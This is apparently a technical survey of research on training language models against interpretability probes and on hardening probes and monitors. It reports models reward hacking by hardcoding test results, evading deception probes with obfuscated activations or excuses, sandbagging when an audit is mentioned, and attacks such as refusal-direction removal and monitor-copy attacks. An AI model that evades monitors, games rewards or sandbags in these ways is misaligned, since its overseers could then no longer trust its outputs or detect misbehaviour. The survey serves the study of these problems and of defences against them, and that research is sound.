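The MASK benchmark measures what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. In one example, a system prompt makes the model a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology, and a user asks whether members have targeted critics. Qwen3-14B answered yes without the pressure and no with it. After training against a linear probe, it answered yes both times.

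Overall honesty on 100 such prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 probes that had hidden units, and 0.75 with 16 linear probes. The improved answers stayed coherent and typically challenged a false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed. Honesty improved even though the training prompts came from Liars' Bench rather than MASK, and a probe fitted on Liars' Bench separates honest from dishonest answers on MASK with an AUROC of only 0.73.

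These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The researchers chose each model version by its MASK score and report that same score, which favours versions that happened to do well on these prompts. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the ranking of the probe types is uncertain. The scores by category are even less precise. The disinformation scores are all multiples of a sixth, so that category may contain as few as six prompts. The honesty results also cover only continuously updated probes, so they don't show whether a frozen probe would have failed here as it did for harmfulness.

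### Reading the concept after training

To test whether the concepts were still linearly decodable, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models and used the best layer. For models trained with continuously updated probes, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. On three other datasets, AUROC fell by at most 0.06.

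The concept also remained decodable after training against frozen probes, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness. This is expected from the translation example, because a shift leaves the distance between the classes unchanged. Decodability alone therefore can't distinguish an improved model from one that has only evaded its probe, so the developer also has to measure behaviour.

The main test used answers from existing datasets rather than answers written by the edited models. It shows that these models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text they process. To catch an edited model's own remaining misbehaviour, an operator would need examples of it, which become rarer as training succeeds.

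### Preference pairs, penalties and ensembles

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two other ways of using a probe in training. In its experiments, Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with no alignment training, responds to toxic online comments. The probes are linear and apply to the average activation over a response.

In the preference-based method, the model writes five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The response with the lowest toxicity score from the probe becomes the preferred one, y⁺, and the one with the highest score becomes the rejected one, y⁻. DPO then minimizes

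−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where π is the trained model's probability of writing the response, π₀ is the original model's, and σ is the logistic function. For comparison, a separate text classifier chose the pairs in another run.

The gradient-based method is for developers who want to train on toxic text without making the model more toxic. The model learns to predict toxic comments, and its loss has an added term, the toxicity probability that a frozen probe assigns to the model's activations. Gradients pass through the probe into the model.

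Wehner and Fritz also trained with ensembles of ten probes, each fitted on a different sample of 500 responses. For DPO they averaged the ten probes' probabilities, and for the gradient-based method they alternated between the probes. They measured AUC for held-out probes, fitted before training but never used in it, and for probes retrained on the finished model. Toxicity before training was 0.22 to 0.23.

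| Method | Share of toxic responses | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic data, no probe | 0.38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic data, one probe | 0.35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic data, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with probes clearly reduced toxicity and left it easy to detect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the features the probe uses because the model must distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. A simpler explanation is that the probe only ranks finished texts and DPO sends no gradient through it, so nothing pushes the activations across the probe's boundary. Neither explains the low AUC after training with the text classifier, though that result may be partly chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each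 experiment once, and toxic responses are rare after training, so these AUCs are uncertain.

The penalty had little effect on toxicity, since the difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three responses out of 100. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 didn't consistently help either. The method has a built-in weakness here because the comments in the training data are fixed, so the model can lower its penalty only by changing its activations, not by writing something less toxic. Wehner and Fritz believe the scores fell while the order of toxic and non-toxic examples stayed the same, so that lowering the threshold restores much of the accuracy. The same kind of shift defeated the frozen probes in the harmfulness experiments.

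Ensembles helped held-out probes after DPO but made no difference with the penalty. Because retrained probes worked well in all four runs that used probes, Wehner and Fritz conclude that an ensemble adds little when retraining is possible. The ensemble's ten probes came from the same model and the same kind of data, yet the average cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. So a large angle between two probes, including the 90-degree rotation in the harmfulness experiments, doesn't by itself show that the model's representation has changed much.

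### A probe in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a deception probe lowers the reward. Models are trained to write code that passes tests, and they sometimes cheat by hardcoding the expected results. This cheating arises naturally from the task, whereas earlier studies rewarded harmful output directly.

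A model trained against a deception probe may be honest, or it may conceal its deception in one of two ways. With obfuscated activations, the model writes deceptive text but its internal representation no longer triggers the probe. With an obfuscated policy, the model changes its text in a way that evades the probe, typically by including a justification for cheating.

The difference between a reward and a loss follows from the gradient of the average probe score. If y is a text the model writes, s(y) its score and π(y) the probability of writing it, then

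∇E[s] = E[ s(y) · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇s(y) ].

The ∇log π term changes which texts the model writes, while the ∇s term changes the activations the model computes for a fixed text. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, treat the reward as a constant when differentiating, so they use only the ∇log π term. Training with a probe in the loss, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, keeps the model's answers fixed and uses only the ∇s term.

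Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a probe penalty in the reward encourages obfuscated policies but not obfuscated activations. They did find obfuscated activations, but these appeared with or without the penalty because representations drift during reinforcement learning. An operator may therefore need to refit a monitoring probe after reinforcement learning even if nobody trained the model against it.

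Honest models emerged when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty for departing from the original model were high enough. An invented example shows why both can matter. Suppose an honest program earns an average task reward of 0.6 because it fails some tests, while a cheating program earns 1. The probe gives a score of 0.1 to honest programs, 0.9 to plain cheating and 0.2 to cheating with an excuse. The original model produces these 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. With reward R equal to the task reward minus λ times the probe score, and a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β). This gives:

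| KL weight β | Probe penalty λ | Honest | Plain cheating | Cheating with an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 82% | 0% | 18% |

With a weak KL penalty, adding the probe mostly replaces plain cheating with cheating accompanied by an excuse. The original model rarely wrote such excuses, so a stronger KL penalty discourages them enough that honesty becomes the better option. The probe is still necessary, because without it the model mostly cheats at either KL weight. In practice, a high KL weight also limits what the model can learn about the task.

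How much protection the reward offers is disputed. One objection is that reinforcement learning reaches the same result more slowly, because it makes any text that earns the reward and escapes the probe more likely, and long training gives the model many chances to find one. This correctly describes how a model can learn to produce such texts, which is an obfuscated policy. The objection is less convincing about activations, because at any point in training the model computes only one set of activations for a given text. The reward can therefore favour one text over another, but not one internal representation of the same text over another. Whether this distinction still protects a probe after much longer training is an empirical question.

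### The dispute over training on model internals

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the argument that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the tools that examine its reasoning to detect misbehavior, and training on those tools would teach the model to defeat them. Byrnes also quotes a 2022 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says such training selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

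Byrnes agrees with this warning for language models. He makes an exception for a design modelled on his view of the brain, in which a learned picture of the world and a set of desires update separately. The interpretability tool reads the picture of the world, but the reward changes only the desires, so training doesn't directly alter what the tool reads. However, he later added that if the system happens to form a deceptive plan that the tool misses, the reward will still make such plans more common.

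Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research in this area in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (February 2026). He points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

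In the comments on his post, one critic replied that the main issue is having a held-out detector. Developers who train on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing deeper to check. The critic also expected companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone had shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. If training defeats linear probes, non-linear probes may still work, and so may probes for other concepts.

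Nanda was more worried about refitted probes than frozen ones. He expected that after training against a frozen probe, a developer could probably fit a new one, whereas regular refitting would push the model towards representations that no probe can read easily. He also thought refitting would probably make the training more effective. The September experiments support him on frozen probes and on the effectiveness of refitting. His main worry did not come true in those experiments, since new probes lost at most 0.04 AUROC on data like their training data. However, the model went through only 50 updates, and some later layers became harder to read when the probes were retrained.

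A commenter worried that reinforcement learning might teach a form of concealment that works against many probes, whereas gradients through a probe will most likely defeat only that probe. Nanda, by contrast, considered training without such gradients less concerning, though he accepted that it could still break the probe. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model and task with the same held-out detectors, so the question remains open.

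Nanda also argues that training tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. This helps explain why results differ between experiments. In the harmfulness experiments, nothing rewarded harmful answers, so the model lost little by giving them up. In the coding tasks, cheating earned a higher reward, and honest behaviour required a strong KL penalty as well as the probe. Another experiment used a small artificial network that couldn't do its task without the hidden quantity. Training it against a linear probe refitted every two steps reduced a fresh probe's AUROC to 0.62 at the targeted layer, but later layers still used the quantity.

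## Training the model so that the probe keeps working

Refitting adapts the probe to a changing model. A developer can also keep the probe simple and train the model to withstand attacks. Some methods train the model to behave safely even when an opponent alters its activations, so that it still gives no harmful answer to a request the probe misses. Others train it to produce a signal that the probe can detect under attack. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against refitted probes left the concept linearly decodable, but it didn't prepare the model for an opponent who tries to hide the concept.

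### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the min-max objective to the whole model instead of to a probe. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. Each harmful prompt comes with a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, train the weights θ to solve

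min over θ of Σ L( g(f(x) + δ), y ), where δ minimizes L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The loss L is low when the model gives the listed answer a high probability. This version is called targeted because the opponent aims for a particular harmful answer. In earlier, untargeted versions, the opponent only pushed the model away from the correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

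One round of training works as follows:

1. Take a harmful prompt with its refusal and its harmful answer.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to find the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The search changes activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own budget, and only at the tokens of the prompt.
3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
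4. Preserve ordinary behaviour, either by also training on harmless conversations or by adding a KL anchor on them.

Without step 4, a model could succeed by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL anchor generally preserved performance better than training directly on the conversations.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct as percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench grades answers to open-ended questions. PAIR is an automated attack that uses a second language model.

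| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Attack success, direct requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attack success, GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack success, prefill | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. The last column also includes adversarial changes to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Since the Llama 3 experiment has no run with those changes alone, it can't separate their effect from that of the changes in deeper layers.

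LAT took about nine times as much compute as refusal training. R2D2, an older defence that searches for adversarial text during training, took more than 6,500 times as much.

### Replacing the search with a known direction

Most of LAT's extra compute goes into the search for δ. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, avoid the search by using a direction that they can calculate from averages:

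r = mean activation of harmful prompts − mean activation of harmless prompts.

The refusal feature, r, is the direction of a difference-of-means probe for harmful prompts. It is removed from an activation with the same kind of projection that R-LACE uses, so the model has to recognise a harmful request from what remains.

Yu and colleagues chose this change because four existing attacks moved activations roughly opposite to r. Restoring the feature to its usual value for harmful prompts made those attacks far less effective. They also argue that removing the feature approximates the worst possible change, because directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging when compared with 99 random ones. This test is weak in 4,096 dimensions. If the model's preference for refusing responds roughly linearly to small changes, a direction with a cosine of only 0.05 to the worst one would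 usually do more damage than any of the 99 random ones.

The method, ReFAT, recalculates r every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. It removes the feature from a random share of the harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse them anyway. To preserve ordinary behaviour, it also trains on 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B as percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is out of 10, and the last row, which shows the number of forward and backward passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

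| | Original | Refusal training | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.24 | 6.85 | 6.54 | 6.98 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 97.2 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Attack success, GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Attack success, refusal feature removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 10.4 |
| Forward/backward passes | 0/0 | 1/1 | 11/11 | 1.5/1 |

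As expected, ReFAT's largest advantage is on the change it was trained to resist. On the two text attacks, neither method is better overall. Yu and colleagues tested the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, so the two models also differ in training data. Attacks on the LAT model succeeded much more often in their tests than in the original evaluation (20.7% instead of 3.3% for PAIR), probably because the test requests and the automated graders differ.

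On Mistral 7B, ReFAT lowered GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 16.6%, but the model also answered fewer of the harmless XSTest requests, 88.4% instead of 92.4%. On Gemma 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 61.4% to 11.6%, and the MMLU score hardly changed. Some of the remaining failures on Llama involved answers in other languages. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating r from a more varied set of prompts.

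ReFAT protects the model's refusals but doesn't make the probe work again. Once the refusal feature is removed, a probe that uses only the direction r gives harmful and harmless prompts the same score, even if the trained model still refuses the harmful ones. An operator who also wants to log attempted misuse would need another probe.

### What later tests found

MMLU and MT-Bench may miss some of the damage LAT does to ordinary abilities. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that LAT lowered Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.4% to 60.4%, but lowered its MMLU score only from 63.8% to 61.9%. The GSM8K result needs confirmation, because in the same table another defence has the same pair of MMLU and GSM8K scores on two different models, which looks like a copying error.

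LAT's protection was also uneven in the DeepRefusal paper's tests. Prefill attacks never succeeded against the LAT model, but removing the refusal direction worked 91% of the time, almost as often as on the original model. DeepRefusal removes a fixed refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training and also trains on answers that begin harmfully. It reduced the success rate of both attacks to below 1% and kept the model's GSM8K score at 72.4%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, lower than LAT's 6.52.

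Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Removing the direction from the finished model then succeeded 75.8% of the time, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT. The two studies used different training data and removal schedules, so it isn't clear whether a fixed direction is better in general.

How often removal happens also matters. With no removal, the model wrongly refused 20% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Removal with probability 0.5 raised this to 28.5%, and removal at every opportunity raised it to 49.5%.

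Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how untargeted LAT changes the activations of Llama 2 7B. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original model. A concentrated signal might be easier for a probe to read, but it also gives an attacker fewer directions to suppress. After the researchers removed each model's refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't establish that LAT made the model weaker. Plots of the activations suggested that LAT made harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate, but the researchers did not fit probes to test this.

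A search around each training prompt also can't cover prompts that are far from all of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings and translations. They use a second language model to generate varied prompts for each harmful answer, then apply adversarial changes to the embeddings of those prompts. They prove that if the absolute value of the worst-case loss never exceeds M, its average on generated prompts differs from its average on real ones by at most 2Md, where d measures how far the distribution of generated prompts is from the real one. The bound is useful only if d is small, which is hard to check for natural language. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods.

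Other researchers have tried to make LAT more efficient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a version that trains fewer parameters. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) replaces examples of harmful requests with abstract statements about personality. It reports that eight training steps reduced the success of six attacks by 82% on average. Its main experiment stopped at step 30 because the model then began to lose ordinary abilities.

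### Activation watermarking

An attacker who can copy a monitor can test prompts against the copy without the operator noticing. Activation watermarking, which Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, makes an exact copy impossible without a secret key. An ordinary probe looks for a direction that the model already uses. Here the provider picks a random direction and trains the model to use it:

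1. Use the secret key to generate a random direction w at one layer.
2. Fine-tune the model so that its activations point towards w when it writes a harmful answer and towards −w when it writes a harmless one.
3. While the model is in use, average the cosine similarity between its activations and w over the answer, giving later tokens more weight. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

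For each token, the training loss is

KL − λac for a harmful answer and KL + λac for a harmless one,

where c is the cosine similarity and λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight a rises from 0 to 1 over the part of the answer used for training, which in a harmful answer starts where the harmful content begins. The KL term again keeps the model close to the original.

The key protects the monitor because random directions in a large space are almost at right angles to each other. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016. A copy of the monitor made with a different key therefore measures something largely unrelated to what the real monitor measures.

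Aremu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. The watermark monitor missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers across four families of attack. An ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers missed between 33% and 86%, and did better than the watermark monitor on only one family. When the attack search could test attempts against a copy of the monitor it was targeting, the ordinary probe missed 93% of harmful answers, the better of two text classifiers missed 79%, and the watermark monitor missed 37%.

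The 37% miss rate probably overstates the watermark's protection. The watermark missed 68% when the same kind of search ignored the monitor, so practising on a copy of the monitor made the attack less effective, and an attacker could skip that step. Even then, the watermark would have a substantial advantage over the ordinary probe, which missed 93%.

Fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics processor, and checking an answer adds almost no computation. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in programming. A provider can also give each rule its own direction to identify which rule an answer broke. In a test with 20 invented people, the monitor was right 80% of the time about whose secret the model had disclosed, compared with 5% for guessing.

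The attacker in these tests could not query the monitor or see its alarms. The provider also has to keep the fine-tuned weights private, because training writes the secret direction into them. If the key leaks, the provider has to fine-tune the model again with a new key.

### Obfuscated adversarial training

Obfuscated adversarial training, which Bailey and colleagues introduced, trains the model to keep harmfulness visible to a probe while an opponent tries to hide it. This step changes only the model's weights, not the probe. In a 2026 analysis of two small Llama checkpoints, each from a single training run, the method made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

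### What each approach requires

All four methods change the model's weights, so a company that only rents access to a model can't apply them itself. Hardening a probe requires only permission to read the activations.

| Approach | What it protects | Extra work during training | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Refusals | A search before each update | Nothing |
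| Refusal feature adversarial training | Refusals | Half an extra forward pass per update | Nothing |
| Activation watermarking | The monitor's signal | One fine-tuning run per key | The key and the fine-tuned weights |
| Obfuscated adversarial training | The probe's signal | Repeated searches against a fixed probe | Nothing |

A developer who publishes a model's weights can use any of these methods except watermarking. A provider that keeps its weights private could combine watermarking with one of the methods that protect refusals, but it would have to test the combination, because fine-tuning for refusals could weaken a watermark added earlier and the losses in ordinary performance could add up. Both would also have to repeat the training for each new version of the model, whereas a separate probe only has to be refitted on recorded activations.

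## Whether a hardened probe still tracks the concept

A probe may resist attacks because it tracks the wrong feature. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They fine-tuned small models to fail school mathematics problems whenever the prompt mentioned an external audit. They then revised the training data twice to defeat a detector that examines only the answers, and its AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560. A probe fitted on the first version and then frozen still distinguished the revised model from the original with an AUC of 1.000. However, a probe of this kind also flagged at least 99% of the examples from models fine-tuned on harmless data. It had learned to detect fine-tuning itself, and rewording the training answers could not hide that.

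### Three tests of faithfulness

Researchers can test whether a probe responds to the concept itself by measuring its accuracy on independently built data, intervening on the activation, and checking which parts of the input score high.

Independent data help only if they separate the concept from whatever accompanied it in training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmfulness probes for the abliterated Llama model had an AUROC of 0.85 on new examples from the collection used to fit them, and 0.95 to 0.98 on three other sets. One of those sets combined requests about threats to national security and public safety with ordinary harmless instructions, so a probe that only recognised dangerous topics could do well on it. An honesty probe had the opposite problem, scoring 1.00 on another part of Liars' Bench, the collection used to fit it, but only 0.73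 on MASK.

An intervention tests a probe by changing an activation in the way the probe associates with the concept, then letting the model continue from the changed activation. For example, if a probe detects whether a sentence's subject is plural, changing the activation so that the probe classifies a singular subject as plural should make the model choose a plural verb. An accurate probe can fail this test because an activation can contain information that the model never uses.

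The location test compares where the probe's score is high with where a person has marked the concept, such as in a region of an image or a stretch of text. For example, a probe for horses should respond to the horse and not to the field around it.

Robustness does not guarantee that a probe tracks the concept, because the min-max objective includes the label y but not the concept itself. Suppose every harmful example in a training set comes from a web forum and every harmless one from an encyclopaedia. The labels for "harmful" and "from a forum" are then identical, so any probe has the same worst-case loss whichever one the labels are meant to represent. A low loss shows that the probe can separate the two groups under attack, but not what it uses to separate them. The objective also doesn't measure how later layers use the activation or which words produced the score, so robustness guarantees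 nothing about either.

### When robustness helps and when it harms

Adversarial training can still make a probe more faithful to the concept. Many weak correlations in a training set are accidents of how the data was collected, and worst-case training gives less weight to features that a small change can reverse, as in the example with 101 features. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained image networks rely on features that match human perception better than the features ordinary networks use.

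For large Euclidean budgets, the hardened direction approaches the difference between the class means. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites earlier evidence that this direction is less sensitive to noise than the direction of a fitted linear classifier. But the difference between the means includes every feature that differs on average between the classes, even those that only regularly accompany the concept.

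Worst-case training also favours features whose signal is hard to cancel, whatever they represent. Suppose the presence or absence of harmful intent shifts one feature up or down by 1, and alarming vocabulary shifts another by 3 in the same way. An opponent who can move each feature by 1 can cancel the intent signal, but a shift of 2 from vocabulary remains. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the best hardened probe then uses only the vocabulary feature.

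A budget can also be so large that the permitted changes alter the concept itself. Suppose one feature is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the model treats the concept as present whenever this feature is positive. A companion feature is +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the concept in 90% of examples. The developer can choose a probe that uses either feature.

With a budget of 0.5 per feature, the opponent can't change the sign of either feature. The concept probe scores 100% under attack and the companion probe 90%, so adversarial training selects the concept probe. With a budget of 1.5, the opponent can move the concept feature from +1 to −0.5, and the model then treats the concept as absent. The table shows the accuracy of both probes at this budget.

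| Probe | No attack | Under attack, original labels | Under attack, labels updated to match the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept feature | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Companion feature | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so it selects the companion probe over the concept probe. The concept probe seems to fail every time, even though it correctly detects that the concept has changed. The opponent can set the concept feature to zero for every example, so no combination of the two features does better than the companion probe under the original labels.

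Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made this argument for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They found small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class, while robust models' predictions stayed the same. They also showed that defending models against ordinary adversarial examples makes them more vulnerable to these changes.

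Any budget below 1 is safe in the example, because the concept itself changes at a distance of 1. People can't judge an altered activation by looking at it, as they can an altered digit, but a developer can run the rest of the model on it. If the output changes as though the concept had changed, the original label no longer applies.

### Measuring what an intervention changes

An intervention may change the output by altering something other than the concept. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore use separate validation probes, trained on different data, to check both the target property and properties that should stay the same. A validation probe assigns a probability to each possible value of a property. The distance δ between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences.

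Completeness, C, measures how fully the intervention changed the target property. If P is the validation probe's output after the intervention, then

C = 1 − δ(P, P*) for changing the property to a new value,

C = 1 − (k/(k−1)) · δ(P, U) for removing the property.

P* gives the new value a probability of 1, k is the number of possible values, and U gives each of them the same probability. Selectivity, S, measures how little another property changed:

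S = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before)/m.

Q is the validation probe's output for that other property, and m is the largest distance from Q_before that any change could produce. Canby and colleagues average C and S over the test examples and define reliability as their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS/(C + S).

If an intervention is meant to turn a singular subject into a plural one, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probabilities for another property move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each, δ is 0.2 and m is 0.7, so selectivity is 0.71 and reliability is 0.80. Doing nothing gives a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. A removal should instead leave the validation probe evenly split between "singular" and "plural". If the probe still gives "singular" 0.8, it is 0.3 away from an even split, so completeness is only 0.4.

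Canby and colleagues tested BERT on Wikipedia sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a gap. The target property was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural. The other property was whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") was singular or plural, when that noun wasn't the subject. The validation probes identified the target property with 99.4% accuracy and the other property with 88.4%.

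Three of the interventions are gradient-based. They fit a probe with hidden units, then search within a max-norm limit for a change to the activation that makes the probe predict the opposite grammatical number. Adversarial training uses the same searches, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The other three interventions use linear projections. INLP and R-LACE remove directions from the activation, while AlterRep uses the directions found by INLP to move the activation to the other side of the probes' boundaries. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

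| Intervention | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Gradient, changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradient, changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Projection, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Projection, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
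| R-LACE | Projection, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, while the gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, a linear probe's direction could pass the intervention test in a model's last layers but fail it in the middle layers.

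The low completeness of INLP and R-LACE should be interpreted cautiously, because the validation probes had never seen activations without grammatical number in training. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces such an activation. Canby and colleagues consider this a problem with removing a property at all, and recommend changing its value instead.

The gradient-based results also matter for choosing a budget, because changes within a max-norm limit of 0.112 per entry usually made an independent probe predict the opposite grammatical number. Hardening a probe against changes of that size would train it to predict "singular" for activations that another probe classifies as plural. The independent probe might also have been fooled, since attacks often transfer between classifiers, so BERT's behaviour is better evidence. BERT normally chose the right verb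 form 98.6% of the time. At larger limits, the gradient-based changes reduced this accuracy about as much as AlterRep, which made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time. If a changed activation makes BERT itself choose a plural verb, the original "singular" label is hard to defend.

However, because selectivity is low, a change in behaviour can't be attributed to the subject's number alone. Some of the side effects probably occur because Canby and colleagues left the natural correlation between the two properties in the data for the intervention probes. They used ordinary probes, so whether hardening improves selectivity is an open question.

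### Why probes learn what accompanies the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the concept's own features. The trained probe still gave some weight to other features.

This can happen even when the concept feature alone classifies every example correctly. For example, suppose each activation is a pair (concept feature, companion feature). The mild examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the two features agree, and the strong examples are (3, −1) and (−3, 1), where they disagree. If a probe uses only the concept feature, the mild examples are 1 away from its boundary. Giving both features equal weight puts all four examples √2 ≈ 1.41 away, so the linear probe with the widest margin relies on the companion as much as on the concept. That probe can't classify a mild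 example in which the features disagree, such as (1, −1), because it scores zero.

On this training set, hardening strengthens the preference for the mixed probe, even though that probe is less faithful to the concept. With a Euclidean budget of 1.2, an opponent can defeat the concept probe on both mild examples but cannot defeat the mixed probe on any of the four examples.

Better data can correct this. If the developer adds (1, −1) as a positive example and (−1, 1) as a negative one, the widest-margin weights become 1 for the concept and 0 for the companion. The strong examples were too far from the boundary to affect the weights. So a dataset needs examples in which the concept and its companion disagree, including some that are borderline cases of the concept.

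Canby and colleagues took a similar precaution with their validation probes by discarding examples until the two properties were independent. This requires knowing which property is correlated with the concept and having labels for it. They also object that Kumar and colleagues and related critics tested only linear removal, followed by fine-tuning to see whether the model could learn to use the property again. Someone explaining an existing model wants to know whether it already uses the property. The objection limits what the criticism proves about interventions, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction tracks only the concept. Even AlterRep, the most reliable method in the last layer, had a selectivity of 0.72.

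Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from companions. Their study concerns images only, and uses a 50-layer image classifier and 148 concepts such as buildings, dogs and cars. For each concept, they:

1. Trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
2. Collected 50 other images that did not contain the concept but that the probe flagged.
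3. Trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the concept.
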